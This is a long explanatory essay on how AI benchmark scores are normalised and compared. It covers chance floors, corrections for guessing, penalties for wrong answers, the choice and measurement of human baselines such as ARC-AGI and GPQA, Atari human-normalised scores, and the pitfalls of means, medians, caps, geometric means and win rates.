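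The copula was fitted to real answers from other employees, while the language models were given only profiles, so the comparison might be unfair. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also gave a copula the profiles, and this didn't raise its score in cross-validation, which tests a model on people left out of the fitting. That only partly resolves the concern, because a copula needs a sample of human answers and a language model can be used without one. Which of the two scores higher also depends on how the measures are weighted. With more weight on group differences and on an indirect effect of employees' attitudes on their performance, the best language model scored 0.80 and the copula 0.70.

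The floor can differ greatly between questionnaires scored with the same statistic. Tucker's φ measures how closely the underlying groups of questions match in two sets of answers, with 1 for a perfect match. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the models averaged 0.86. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the labels of the questions, which destroys any real correspondence, the average was still 0.76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than expected from shuffling. On a questionnaire about work performance, the models averaged 0.83, but the average after shuffling was 0.37. The 0.83 was therefore much better evidence that the models had reproduced the structure of the human answers.

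### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a system knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If the chance level is c, its expected score is p = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives

k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

With four options, c is 0.25, so a score of 40% becomes 0.15/0.75, or 20%, and a score of 70% becomes 0.45/0.75, or 60%. The ratio between the two scores rises from 1.75 to 3. Since a corrected score of zero marks only the level of random guessing, the ratio of 3 doesn't show that one system is three times as capable as the other.

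Cohen's kappa uses the same formula to measure agreement between two judges, with c as the agreement expected by chance. Two judges who each pass 90% of submissions at random will agree on 82% of them, since both pass 81% and both fail 1%. An observed agreement of 82% therefore gives them a kappa of 0.

The correction assumes that a system either knows an answer or guesses evenly among all the options, and real systems often do neither. Suppose a model can rule out two of the four options on every question but can't choose between the other two. It scores 50% on average, which the correction lowers to 33%, even though the model knows none of the answers. The corrected score properly ranks this model above a guesser but overestimates the share of answers it knows.

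Abstention causes a larger error. A model that can answer 40% of the questions and leaves the rest blank scores 40%, which the formula reduces to 20%. A model that can answer only 20% and guesses on the other 80% also scores 40% on average, so it gets the same corrected score. If the evaluator has recorded blanks separately from errors, another version of the correction can distinguish the two models. It subtracts the number of wrong answers divided by m − 1 from the number of right answers. Per hundred questions, the first model still scores 40 because it has no wrong answers. The second has 40 right and 60 wrong on average, so it scores 40 − 60/3 = 20.

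Scores can also fall below the chance level through bad luck, because a question's wrong options match common misconceptions, or because the grader can't read a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of −0.20 for one of the systems they asked to write grading programs. They counted a missing verdict as an error, and such systems often failed to deliver a working program, so the negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the system's judgement was worse than chance. Raising negative scores to zero raises the average for systems with no ability. On 100 four-option questions, a group of pure guessers would then average about 2% after correction for guessing instead of 0%.

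The formula is least suitable when the floor comes from doing nothing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. With a floor of 38%, the correction turns Claude's score into 26% and GPT-5's into −13%. But the correction assumes that an agent that can't do a task leaves the database alone, whereas these agents usually try something. GPT-5 may have passed many tasks that the idle agent could not, while losing points on impossible requests by trying to fulfil them. Separate scores for tasks that require a change and tasks that don't would show whether this happened, and the floor for the first group would be close to zero.

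### When wrong answers cost points

Most benchmarks score a wrong answer the same as a blank. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that on MMLU a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing always raises a model's expected score. Negative marking removes this incentive by deducting points for errors, which also changes the score expected from a system with no ability.

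If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses w points and a blank earns 0, answering raises the expected score when the probability of being right exceeds w/(1 + w). With w = 1/3 this threshold is 25%, so a blind guesser on a four-option test has an expected score of zero. This is the version of the correction that subtracts the number of wrong answers divided by m − 1, where m is the number of options. With w = 1 the threshold is 50%, and a blind guesser on the same test would average −50 points per hundred questions.

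Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, chose a penalty of 1 for a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions with short written answers. Their Omniscience Index is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

where "all questions" includes blanks and partly correct answers. A score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. A model that knows nothing and answers everything scores about −100, since guesses at written answers almost never succeed, while a model that knows nothing and declines every question scores 0. The score of a system with no knowledge thus depends on how readily it answers.

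Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the idle model would have ranked fourth out of 36 when the benchmark appeared. Only three models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly (39% against 36%), but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. That is about 49% of the whole test, so its index comes to about −10. Whether GPT-5's result is worse than giving no answers depends on how much harm a false answer does. The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, a penalty that may be too small for medical advice and too large for brainstorming.

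Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers, at 68%, but to score 46 it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrong. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so its results can't be compared directly with the 4.8 scored by the leader of 2025. Even on identical questions, the elevenfold ratio of 54 to 4.8 would be a poor measure of improvement, because a model that gives about as many wrong answers as right ones scores near zero however much it knows.

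### When 0% hides ability

The opposite mistake is to read a score of 0% as a complete lack of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that a bad model and an extremely bad one both get 0% on a test that is too hard for them. A system that fails all of 20 comparable tasks could also have a true success rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. It would take about 300 failures in a row to lower this limit to 1%.

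Long tasks with all-or-nothing credit produce many zeros. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on lengthy, repetitive computer work and counts a task as a success only if the agent completes all of it. Five of the eight agents scored 0%, two more scored below 3%, and the best, based on GPT-5.4, scored 11.5%. People completed 82.6% of the tasks. As with the ten-symbol answers in the dispute over emergent abilities, small error rates compound. An agent with a 98% chance of getting each of 50 repetitions right will complete the whole task only 36% of the time. A score near zero therefore doesn't show how close the agent is to success.

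Partial credit recovers some of this information. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), agents carry out experiments, and in the hardest group of tasks they must also decide what to try and when to stop. Four of the seven agents never succeeded on that group. A process score, which credits progress within a task, still separated the agents when computed over all 35 tasks, ranging from 16.3 to 64.4. But partial credit needs its own baseline, because an agent that does nothing gets 30% if the starting state already satisfies three of a grader's ten checks. Someone must also decide how much each step is worth, and a system can collect points for easy preparatory steps without getting closer to completing the hard one.

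Adding easier questions allows a test to measure weaker systems. The most informative questions for a weak system are those it gets right about half the time, because questions it always fails or always passes provide little information about its ability. Adding easy questions to the old test would change the ratios between its scores, so it is safer to report them as a separate set.

A third remedy is to run each task many more times. If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time, and 300 attempts 95% of the time. With thousands of attempts, an evaluator could detect a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The figure to report is the share of attempts that succeed, because a model given many attempts can succeed once by luck. For example, ten random guesses at a four-option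 question include the right answer 94% of the time.

More attempts do not help if the task is broken. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, and systems then solved several that none had solved before. The largest gains came on tasks with misleading specifications, unsuitable computing resources or software that had changed since the task was written. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts 150 recorded failures into agent failures, grader errors, broken tasks and unclear cases before analysing the agents' mistakes. Evaluators can catch many broken tasks before release by checking that the grader always passes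 a solution known to be correct.

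## Choosing and measuring a human reference

To call a system "human-level", an evaluator needs a second reference point above the test's floor. This means deciding which people to test, how many, under what conditions, and how to summarise their results. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without one.

A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found that evaluators measuring human baselines often tested few people, gave people and models different questions, and did not report the uncertainty in the human scores. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites this review and adds that "human" in AI research tends to mean a convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowdworkers. Romero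 and colleagues would rather estimate how the world's population would do.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, includes a checklist for human baselines. Developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. They should also report statistics on the participants' performance, the resources participants could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's test. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. A change in almost any of these details can change whether a model is rated above or below human level.

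### Which people

GPQA Diamond has 198 hard science questions with four options each. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts, who were allowed to search the web. Guessing would score 25%, 9 points below the non-experts. Romero and colleagues put the experts higher, at about 70%, and the leading models at 85–88%. Those models beat both groups whichever expert score is used. But a model at 50% would beat the non-experts and not the experts, and a model at 68% would beat the experts only if their score is 65%.

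The expert score describes a team of specialists more than any one person, because each expert is scored only in their own domain. Suppose a test is one third physics, one third chemistry and one third biology, and a chemist scores 70% on the chemistry and 34% on the rest, for a total of 46%. If the physicists and biologists also score 70% in their own field and 34% elsewhere, a model that scores 60% on the whole test is below the expert average of 70% but above every individual expert's total.

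A reference group can also be well documented but not the one a reader has in mind. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) compares models with what it calls a medical-student reference, a group of 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China, who had all completed their formal training in psychiatry. Beating this reference shows that a model did better than students who are not yet licensed, but not how it compares with practising psychiatrists.

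GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from real jobs, uses working professionals as the reference. Graders compare a model's finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with one that a professional made for the same task, and say which is better. The result is a win rate, which depends on how ties are counted. If a model wins 35 of 100 comparisons, ties 15 and loses 50, it matches or beats the professional 50% of the time but wins only 35% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives 42.5%. The first figure could be used to claim that the model has "reached parity", and either of the others to dispute it.

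### How many people

Suppose 30 members of the public, 30 experts and one model all answer the same 200 questions under the same conditions. The median member of the public scores 60%, the median expert 82% and the model 72%. The model scores above the median person and below the median expert in this sample, but a different sample of 30 people would have produced a somewhat different median.

An evaluator can calculate the likely error in a sample's median without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. A randomly chosen person has a 50% chance of scoring below the population's median, so the number of people in a sample of 30 who score below it behaves like the number of heads in 30 coin tosses. That number is between 10 and 20 about 96% of the time, so the interval from the 10th-lowest to the 21st-lowest score in the sample will contain the population's median about 96%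 of the time. If this interval runs from 53% to 67% for the public and from 78% to 86% for the experts, the model's 72% is above the first interval and below the second, so both comparisons hold. If the model had scored 64%, it would still have beaten the public sample's median of 60%, but the data would not show whether it was above the median of the whole public.

A sample of 30 is much less informative about percentiles near the top. If the model outscored 24 of the 30 members of the public, the best estimate is that it outscores 80% of the population, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 92%. This is enough to conclude that it beats the median person, but not to tell whether it reaches the 90th percentile. Several levels in Morris and colleagues' scheme depend on percentiles that high. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many people.

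How evaluators divide the questions among people also affects what a baseline can show. In the psychiatry test, the 300 students shared 1,737 questions, and six students answered each one, so each student answered about 35. The average over all students is precise because it rests on more than 10,000 answers. But a single student's score could easily be 15 points too high or too low, so these data are weak evidence of how the best tenth of students would do on the whole test.

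None of these intervals accounts for bias in recruitment. If all 30 people study at the same university, the interval describes only that university's students, and testing 3,000 of them would narrow it without removing the bias.

### The average person or a pooled group

The ARC-AGI benchmarks show how much a human reference score can depend on how evaluators combine people's results. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. For ARC-AGI-1, the human reference on the 100 private tasks came from two people, who scored 97% and 98%. If they failed different tasks, counting a task as solved when either person solved it would give the two-person "panel" a score of 100%.

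In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people for the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* (Johnivan, 2025) reported a human average of 60% at launch, while ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, stressed that at least two people had solved each task in two attempts or fewer. *ARC-AGI-2* gives three other averages, which differ in the tasks they cover and how they group attempts. A system that scores 70% is above some of these references and below others.

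| Human reference for ARC-AGI-2 | Value | A system at 70% is |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported at launch | 60% | above |
| Successful attempts, including those on tasks later dropped | 62% | above |
| Successful attempts, pooled over all evaluations | 66% | above |
| Successful attempts, grouped by task | 75% | below |
| Tasks that at least two people solved | 100% | below |

The 60% and the 100% are compatible. If ten people try a task and each has an independent 60% chance of solving it, at least two of them will succeed 99.8% of the time. But any one of them would almost never solve every task in a long test. The 100% therefore means that none of the tasks is beyond human ability, but a typical person would score lower. For a comparable AI figure, one could give the tasks to ten different systems and calculate the percentage of tasks that at least two of the systems solve.

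The 100% is also true by construction, because Chollet and colleagues dropped every task that fewer than two people had solved. Some very hard tasks pass this filter by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task and ten people try it, two or more will succeed 26% of the time. Among such tasks that pass, the testers' average success rate is about 23%, more than double the true rate of 10%. An evaluator who uses the same attempts to select tasks and set the baseline will therefore overestimate human performance. Testing new people on the selected tasks would remove this bias.

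### Time, pay and test items

Chollet and colleagues paid participants $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. This gave participants a reason to abandon hard tasks quickly and look for easier ones. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid puzzles with games that come without instructions, and its testers worked under similar terms. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a small group rushed through the games without trying hard, and the developers excluded their sessions. Players were prompted to finish after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so many people evidently gave up early. More of them might have succeeded with a larger bonus or a fixed set of games to finish, so a system that beats this baseline might not beat the same people if they tried harder.

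People and models should also answer the same questions. For ARC-AGI-1, outside researchers tested crowdworkers on the public tasks, while competition entrants were ranked on private tasks, which Chollet and colleagues describe as generally harder. Comparing the crowdworkers' average on the public tasks with a model's score on the private ones makes the model look worse than it is. For ARC-AGI-2, the developers arranged the public and private evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the two.

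### Which human result sets 100% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system by how many actions it needs compared with people. An action is a move that affects the game, so a system can think for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, gives the score for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. An unfinished level scores 0. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, although its text also gives the maximum as 115%.) A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%.

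The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, a system that finishes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games.

To find h for a level, the developers rank the first-time players who completed it from fewest actions to most and choose the median player. If the number of players is even, they choose whichever of the middle two used more actions, so the third-best player sets the baseline whether four or five people finish. The baseline used to be the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too much influence, because in at least one level an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution.

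Suppose five players finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 actions, and a system needs 60. The system scores 11% against the best player, 16% against the second-best and 25% against the median. Squaring the ratio of human to system actions magnifies the effect of the baseline. In practice, ARC Prize found that its scoring changes, which also raised the cap on a level from 100% to 115%, added only about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and AI systems.

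The median covers only the players who finished the level. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, players completed every level in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten players completed the game r11l, but only 2 of 12 completed sp80, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for its sixth and last level. Because scores on unfinished games are capped, the 12 players' average score on sp80 cannot be above 35%, however few actions they used. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 thus represents someone who finishes every level of every game at the median pace of those who finish it, and an average member of the test group would score well below that.

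A forum commenter, momom2, makes a similar objection and adds that the scoring hides performance above the human level, which makes it close to a pass/fail test. momom2 is right about high scores, since a system that needs half as many actions as people gets at most 115% for a level and 100% overall. But below the human baseline, the score still separates systems that need twice as many actions as people from those that need four times as many.

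When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, its developers contrasted people, who could solve 100% of the games, with AI systems, which scored below 1%. These figures measure different things: the human figure means that at least two people solved each game, while the AI figure is an average efficiency score, with Claude Opus 4.6 in the lead at 0.50%. Comparing completed games is fairer and still shows a large gap. Official runs stop when a system has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so any completed level or game earns at least about 4%. An average of 0.50% therefore means that Opus 4.6 completed at most about one game in eight, while people completed the game in 42% of their plays on the easier public games. Later systems have scored far higher, though how much higher depends on the harness, the software around the model.

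### Whether 57% is more than halfway to a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* uses a human reference, defining AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. A system gets an AGI Score of 100% if it can do all the tasks on the paper's list. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues say that this score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, which is a higher standard than having a degree. Calculus alone is worth 2 points, so a lawyer who has forgotten it cannot score above 98%, and most well-educated adults would probably lose points in several areas.

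At the other end of the scale, a score of 0% means that a system earned no points on any task. This doesn't correspond to any kind of person, since even a young child might earn a few points for common sense, where one sample question asks what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. Zeros for individual abilities can also mean different things. GPT-4 got 0 out of 10 for visual processing because it could not take in images. It also got 0 for reasoning about new problems, but Hendrycks and colleagues call its ability there "negligible", which is not quite the same as having none.

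GPT-5 scores 57% overall, but whether it passes the halfway mark depends on how the ten abilities are weighted. Under the equal weights used, it scored 0 out of 10 on storing long-term memories and an average of 63% on the other nine abilities. If memory storage made up 25% of the total and the other abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 47.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

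*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets the definition as requiring a system to match the adult in every ability, so a system with no long-term memory would fail whatever its total. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system scoring 90% overall on their measure but zero for memory storage would be severely limited by a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and between 30% and 90% of the marks in seven of the other eight abilities.

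## Putting scores between two reference points and averaging them

An evaluator who has measured a test's floor and a human reference can use the two to place every other score. The normalised score is

(x − low) / (high − low)

where x is the raw score, low is the score that becomes 0, and high is the score that becomes 1, or 100%. If the floor of a test is 20 points and the human reference is 70, a system with 45 points gets 25/50, or 50%. The correction for guessing is the same formula with the chance level as low and a perfect score as high.

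Normalising replaces a test's own unit and zero with two anchors, so it doesn't matter whether the raw scores were in seconds or minutes. The low anchor sets which performance counts as zero, and the high anchor sets the unit. Averaging several normalised scores therefore treats going from low to high as worth the same amount on every test. The formula doesn't correct uneven spacing between the anchors, so a score of 50% may not be halfway in ability.

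### Random play and a human tester

Atari video games made this kind of score popular because their raw points can't be compared from one game to another. A good score is 15 in Pong and in the tens of thousands in Battle Zone. In 2015 Google DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned to play 49 of these games from the screen's pixels and the score. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes a scale on which random play is 0% and a professional human games tester is 100%. In more than half the games, DQN performed at more than 75% of the tester's level.

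*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses these reference values, and lists −20.7 for random play in Pong and 14.6 for the tester. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so a program that draws has a raw score of 0 and a normalised score of 20.7/35.3, or 59%.

A score above 100% means the system did better than the tester. In Breakout, where random play gets 1.7 points and the tester 30.5, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives 418.5 for Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. That is 1,447%, or about 14 times as far above random play as the tester was. It doesn't mean the program is 14 times as good at Breakout, because the zero point is a choice, as it is on the Celsius scale, where 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

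A score below 0% means that the system did worse than random play. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports −0.54% for DQN in Asterix, in trials that began from positions in human games. Random play can be worse than doing nothing. In Tennis, random actions lose more points than they win, so a program that learns never to serve, as some do, scores above 0% without playing.

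### World records as the upper reference

The tester was a professional, but not one of the best players in the world. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) collected world records for 58 games and put them on the usual scale. The median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, then a leading Atari program, had a median of about 200%, which had supported claims that such programs were superhuman. When the records were set as 100% instead, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%.

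Both figures correctly describe the same play. Rainbow was well above one tester in a typical game and far below the best human result. The record is the better reference for a claim about the limits of human skill, but it depends on how many people have competed at a game and for how long. Getting 50% of the way to the record may therefore take much more skill in a popular game than in an obscure one. People also set many of the records over several hours, while evaluators usually stopped the programs after 30 minutes. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and removed the time limit, its median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%, but its mean rose from 17% to 25%.

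An earlier program can also serve as the upper reference. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares DQN with Gorila, a version that trains on many computers at once, and reports Gorila's results with either the human tester or DQN as 100%. The choice of reference changes which game shows the bigger improvement. On the human scale, Gorila was ahead of DQN by 550 percentage points in Boxing and 27 in Amidar. On the DQN scale, it was ahead by 32 points in Boxing and 61 in Amidar.

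### A starting solution and a reference solution

RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, uses two solutions to set the scale for each task. The test-taker starts from a working solution that scores 0 and has to improve it. A stronger reference solution, which the test-taker doesn't see, scores 1.

Suppose the task is to make a program faster. The starting solution takes 100 seconds and the reference solution takes 40. A system that cuts the time to 70 seconds scores (70 − 100)/(40 − 100), or 0.5. One that reaches 30 seconds scores 1.17, and one that slows the program to 120 seconds scores −0.33. The formula works even though a lower time is better, because both differences change sign.

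On such a scale, an agent that returns the starting solution unchanged scores exactly 0, so idle agents collect no points. But an agent could also work competently for hours and score 0 because it found no improvement, so a 0 doesn't imply a lack of ability. The level of performance needed to score 1 depends on how much effort went into the reference solution, and is neither a maximum nor the result of an average engineer. If less effort had produced a reference solution of 55 seconds, the system that reached 70 would score 0.67.

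The score also depends on the choice of raw measure. An evaluator who thinks each halving of the running time is an equal step would use the logarithm of the time, and 70 seconds would then score 0.39 against the original reference.

### When a small gap takes over the average

The average of normalised scores has a hidden set of weights. If systems A and B take n tests, the difference between their averages is

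(1/n) × Σ (A's raw score − B's raw score) / (high − low)

so a raw point on each test counts in inverse proportion to the gap between that test's references. A test on which the human barely beats the floor gets an enormous weight per point.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives scores of −16.0 for random play and −14.4 for the human in Double Dunk, a basketball game. The gap is only 1.6 points, so each game point adds 62.5 percentage points to the normalized score. DQN scored −350%, Double DQN 600%, and a tuned version of Double DQN 981%. The tuning gain in Double Dunk alone would raise a 50-game average by 7.6 percentage points. The same tuning raised the raw score in Alien by about two thirds, but the gap between random and human play there is more than 6,000 points, so the gain in Alien would raise the average by only 0.13 percentage points.

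The human may even do worse than random play. In the same set of trials, the reference scores for Video Pinball were 20,452 for random play and 15,641 for the human. This makes the formula's denominator negative, so Double DQN's score of 148,884 becomes −2,670%. The published figure is +2,670%, which matches the formula only after ignoring the denominator's minus sign. Double DQN then gets a positive result, but a program that played exactly as well as the human would get −100%.

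Under a different starting procedure, the references for Video Pinball are 16,257 (random play) and 17,668, which convert Double DQN's 309,942 points to a score of 20,814%. *Atari-5* (2022), which looks for a small set of games that can represent the full 57, lists random play in Video Pinball as 0.0. Replacing 16,257 with 0.0 lowers Double DQN's score to 1,754% and lowers an average over 57 games by 334 percentage points.

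### What medians and caps repair

Researchers noticed the problem before DQN. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari games as a test for AI, one learning method looked far better than its rivals on average, entirely because of its result in the game Zaxxon. The median removed this effect. Another remedy is a cap, which counts every score above some limit as equal to the limit. The two remedies can disagree, as in this invented example with normalised scores in per cent:

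| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Median | Mean with a cap at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 60 | 90 | 2,000 | 433 | 60 | 53 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 58 | 95 | 150 | 82 | 58 | 72 |

A's mean comes almost entirely from task 5. The median doesn't depend on the size of that result, but it also doesn't depend on how badly A did on tasks 1 and 2, so it still puts A ahead. The capped mean puts B ahead, but it treats 150% and 2,000% as equal.

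*The Reactor* (2017), which presents another Atari program, describes both faults in real results. Ten high-scoring games typically explained more than half of the variation between programs, so the mean over 57 games depended mostly on those ten. The median did not reflect progress in hard games. Scoring 2,500 points instead of 0 in Montezuma's Revenge did not raise a program's median, because both scores were below human level.

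The interquartile mean is a compromise that drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) finds that it has narrower confidence intervals than the median, which is useful when training runs are expensive and few. However, *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that scores differ much more between Atari games than between repeated runs of one game. The interquartile mean therefore tends to discard whole games, not just unusually good or bad runs. A program could fail completely at a quarter of the games without affecting its summary score.

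*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) recommends scaling each game's score so that the world record is 100%, capping it there, and taking the mean. Every game then counts to a similar degree, and the high reference leaves room for improvement. A cap is most useful when most systems are still below it. If the cap were at the level of the 2015 tester, strong programs would reach it in most games and the average would hardly distinguish them.

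### When each system wins by the other's yardstick

In a related case, computer engineers compared machines by dividing each result by that of a reference machine, which is normalisation with low set to zero. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, showed that taking the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions.

Suppose A scores 10 and 40 on two tests and B scores 20 on both. Dividing B's scores by A's gives 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% better than A. Dividing A's scores by B's gives 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so now A looks 25% better than B. The hidden weights again cause this reversal. Dividing by A's scores makes a point on the first test count four times as much as a point on the second, while dividing by B's makes them count the same.

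Fleming and Wallace's solution is to use the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. A's is √(10 × 40) = 20 and B's is √(20 × 20) = 20, so the systems tie. The tie holds whichever system is the reference, because dividing all the scores on a test by the same number divides every system's geometric mean by the same factor. SPEC, an industry body that publishes computer benchmarks, adopted this method. According to *SPEC CPU Benchmark*, it divides a reference machine's running time on each program by the tested machine's time (for example, 8,660 seconds / 400 seconds = 21.65), then takes the geometric mean of these ratios.

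Comparing geometric means requires a true zero on every test. Suppose A scores 10 and 40 and B scores 20 and 20, so both have a geometric mean of 20. If we add 10 to every score, the geometric means become 31.6 for A and 30 for B, so A leads. If we instead subtract 5 from the original scores, the means become 13.2 and 15, so B leads. The arithmetic means of the raw scores don't have this problem, since A stays 5 points ahead in all three cases.

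The geometric mean is at least well defined for running times, because they have a true zero. A percentage of correct answers has a true zero as a count, but 0% need not mean no ability, and a game score may start at any number. Normalised scores are even less suited to the geometric mean. Their zero is a chosen reference, a single score of 0% makes the whole mean 0, and a negative score, such as DQN's −0.54% in Asterix, can leave it undefined.

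### Smith's reply

Even for running times, a summary that doesn't depend on the reference machine may be useless to someone buying a computer. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, called the geometric mean "consistently wrong" because it doesn't track the time a machine takes to finish a set of programs. In an example he took from Fleming and Wallace's own article, one program makes up 60% of the work and another 40%. Processor Y takes 10 units of time on the first and 80 on the second. Its weighted average of 38 makes it the slowest of three processors, but its weighted geometric mean of 23.0 is the best of the three.

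Averaging speeds can mislead even more. In another of Smith's examples, two programs require the same number of operations. One computer runs the first program in 1 second and the second in 1,000 seconds, while another computer takes 20 seconds for each. The first computer's average speed in operations per second is ten times the other's, but it takes 1,001 seconds to run both programs, while the other takes 40. Smith advises adding up the time for the whole workload first and comparing it with a reference machine's time only at the end, if a ratio is wanted.

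This also settles the tie between A and B once we know what the scores stand for. Suppose they are jobs completed per hour on two kinds of work. If a customer has 200 jobs of each kind, A needs 20 + 5 = 25 hours and B needs 10 + 10 = 20, so B is better. If the customer instead spends one hour on each kind, A completes 50 jobs and B 40, so A is better. Which system is better depends on the customer's plans, so no formula that uses only the four scores can settle it.

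Mashey (2005), in *Summarizing performance is no mean feat*, writes that benchmarkers had been fighting a "war of means" for decades. He separates analysing a workload from analysing relative performance, which gives the geometric mean a limited defence. A manufacturer that doesn't know what its customers will run can't add up the running times of their programs, but it may still want to say how many times faster its new machine is on a typical program.

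Smith's rule is harder to apply to AI benchmarks because the sum of most scores has no useful meaning. Adding the seconds two programs take to run gives the total running time, but adding points in Pong to marks for an essay doesn't measure anything. The rule works for AI when results share a common quantity, such as jobs completed, hours of staff time saved or money spent, and there is an estimate of how often each kind of job comes up.

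### Win rates depend on who else takes part

Counting wins avoids adding points that mean different things on different tests. A system's win rate on a test is the share of other systems it beats, and its mean win rate is the average over all tests. Early versions of HELM, a broad benchmark of language models, ranked systems by mean win rate. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes a version with 37 models and 16 core groups of tests, and compares the method to a Borda count, an election rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. *fev-bench* (2025), a paper on a forecasting benchmark, proves that mean win rates always put systems in the same order as average ranks, and that Elo-style ratings also do so in the benchmark's setting.

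Win rates use only the order of the systems on each test, so a small gap between references or an odd unit can't distort them. But they depend on which systems are in the pool. Suppose systems A and B take five tests, and then a third system, C, joins the pool.

| System | Score on each of tests 1–3 | Score on each of tests 4–5 | Mean win rate without C | Mean win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
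| A | 82 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 80 | 80 | 40% | 70% |
| C | 60 | 60 | not in the pool | 20% |

Before C joins, A leads because it wins three tests to B's two. Afterwards B leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C is worse than B on every test. B now beats C on tests 1–3, where B used to come last, while A still comes last on tests 4 and 5. The order changed only because C's scores happened to fall between A's and B's on those last two tests, though the new order is arguably fairer, since A's wins were narrow and its losses were large. B's developer could have produced the change on purpose by entering a weaker version of B.

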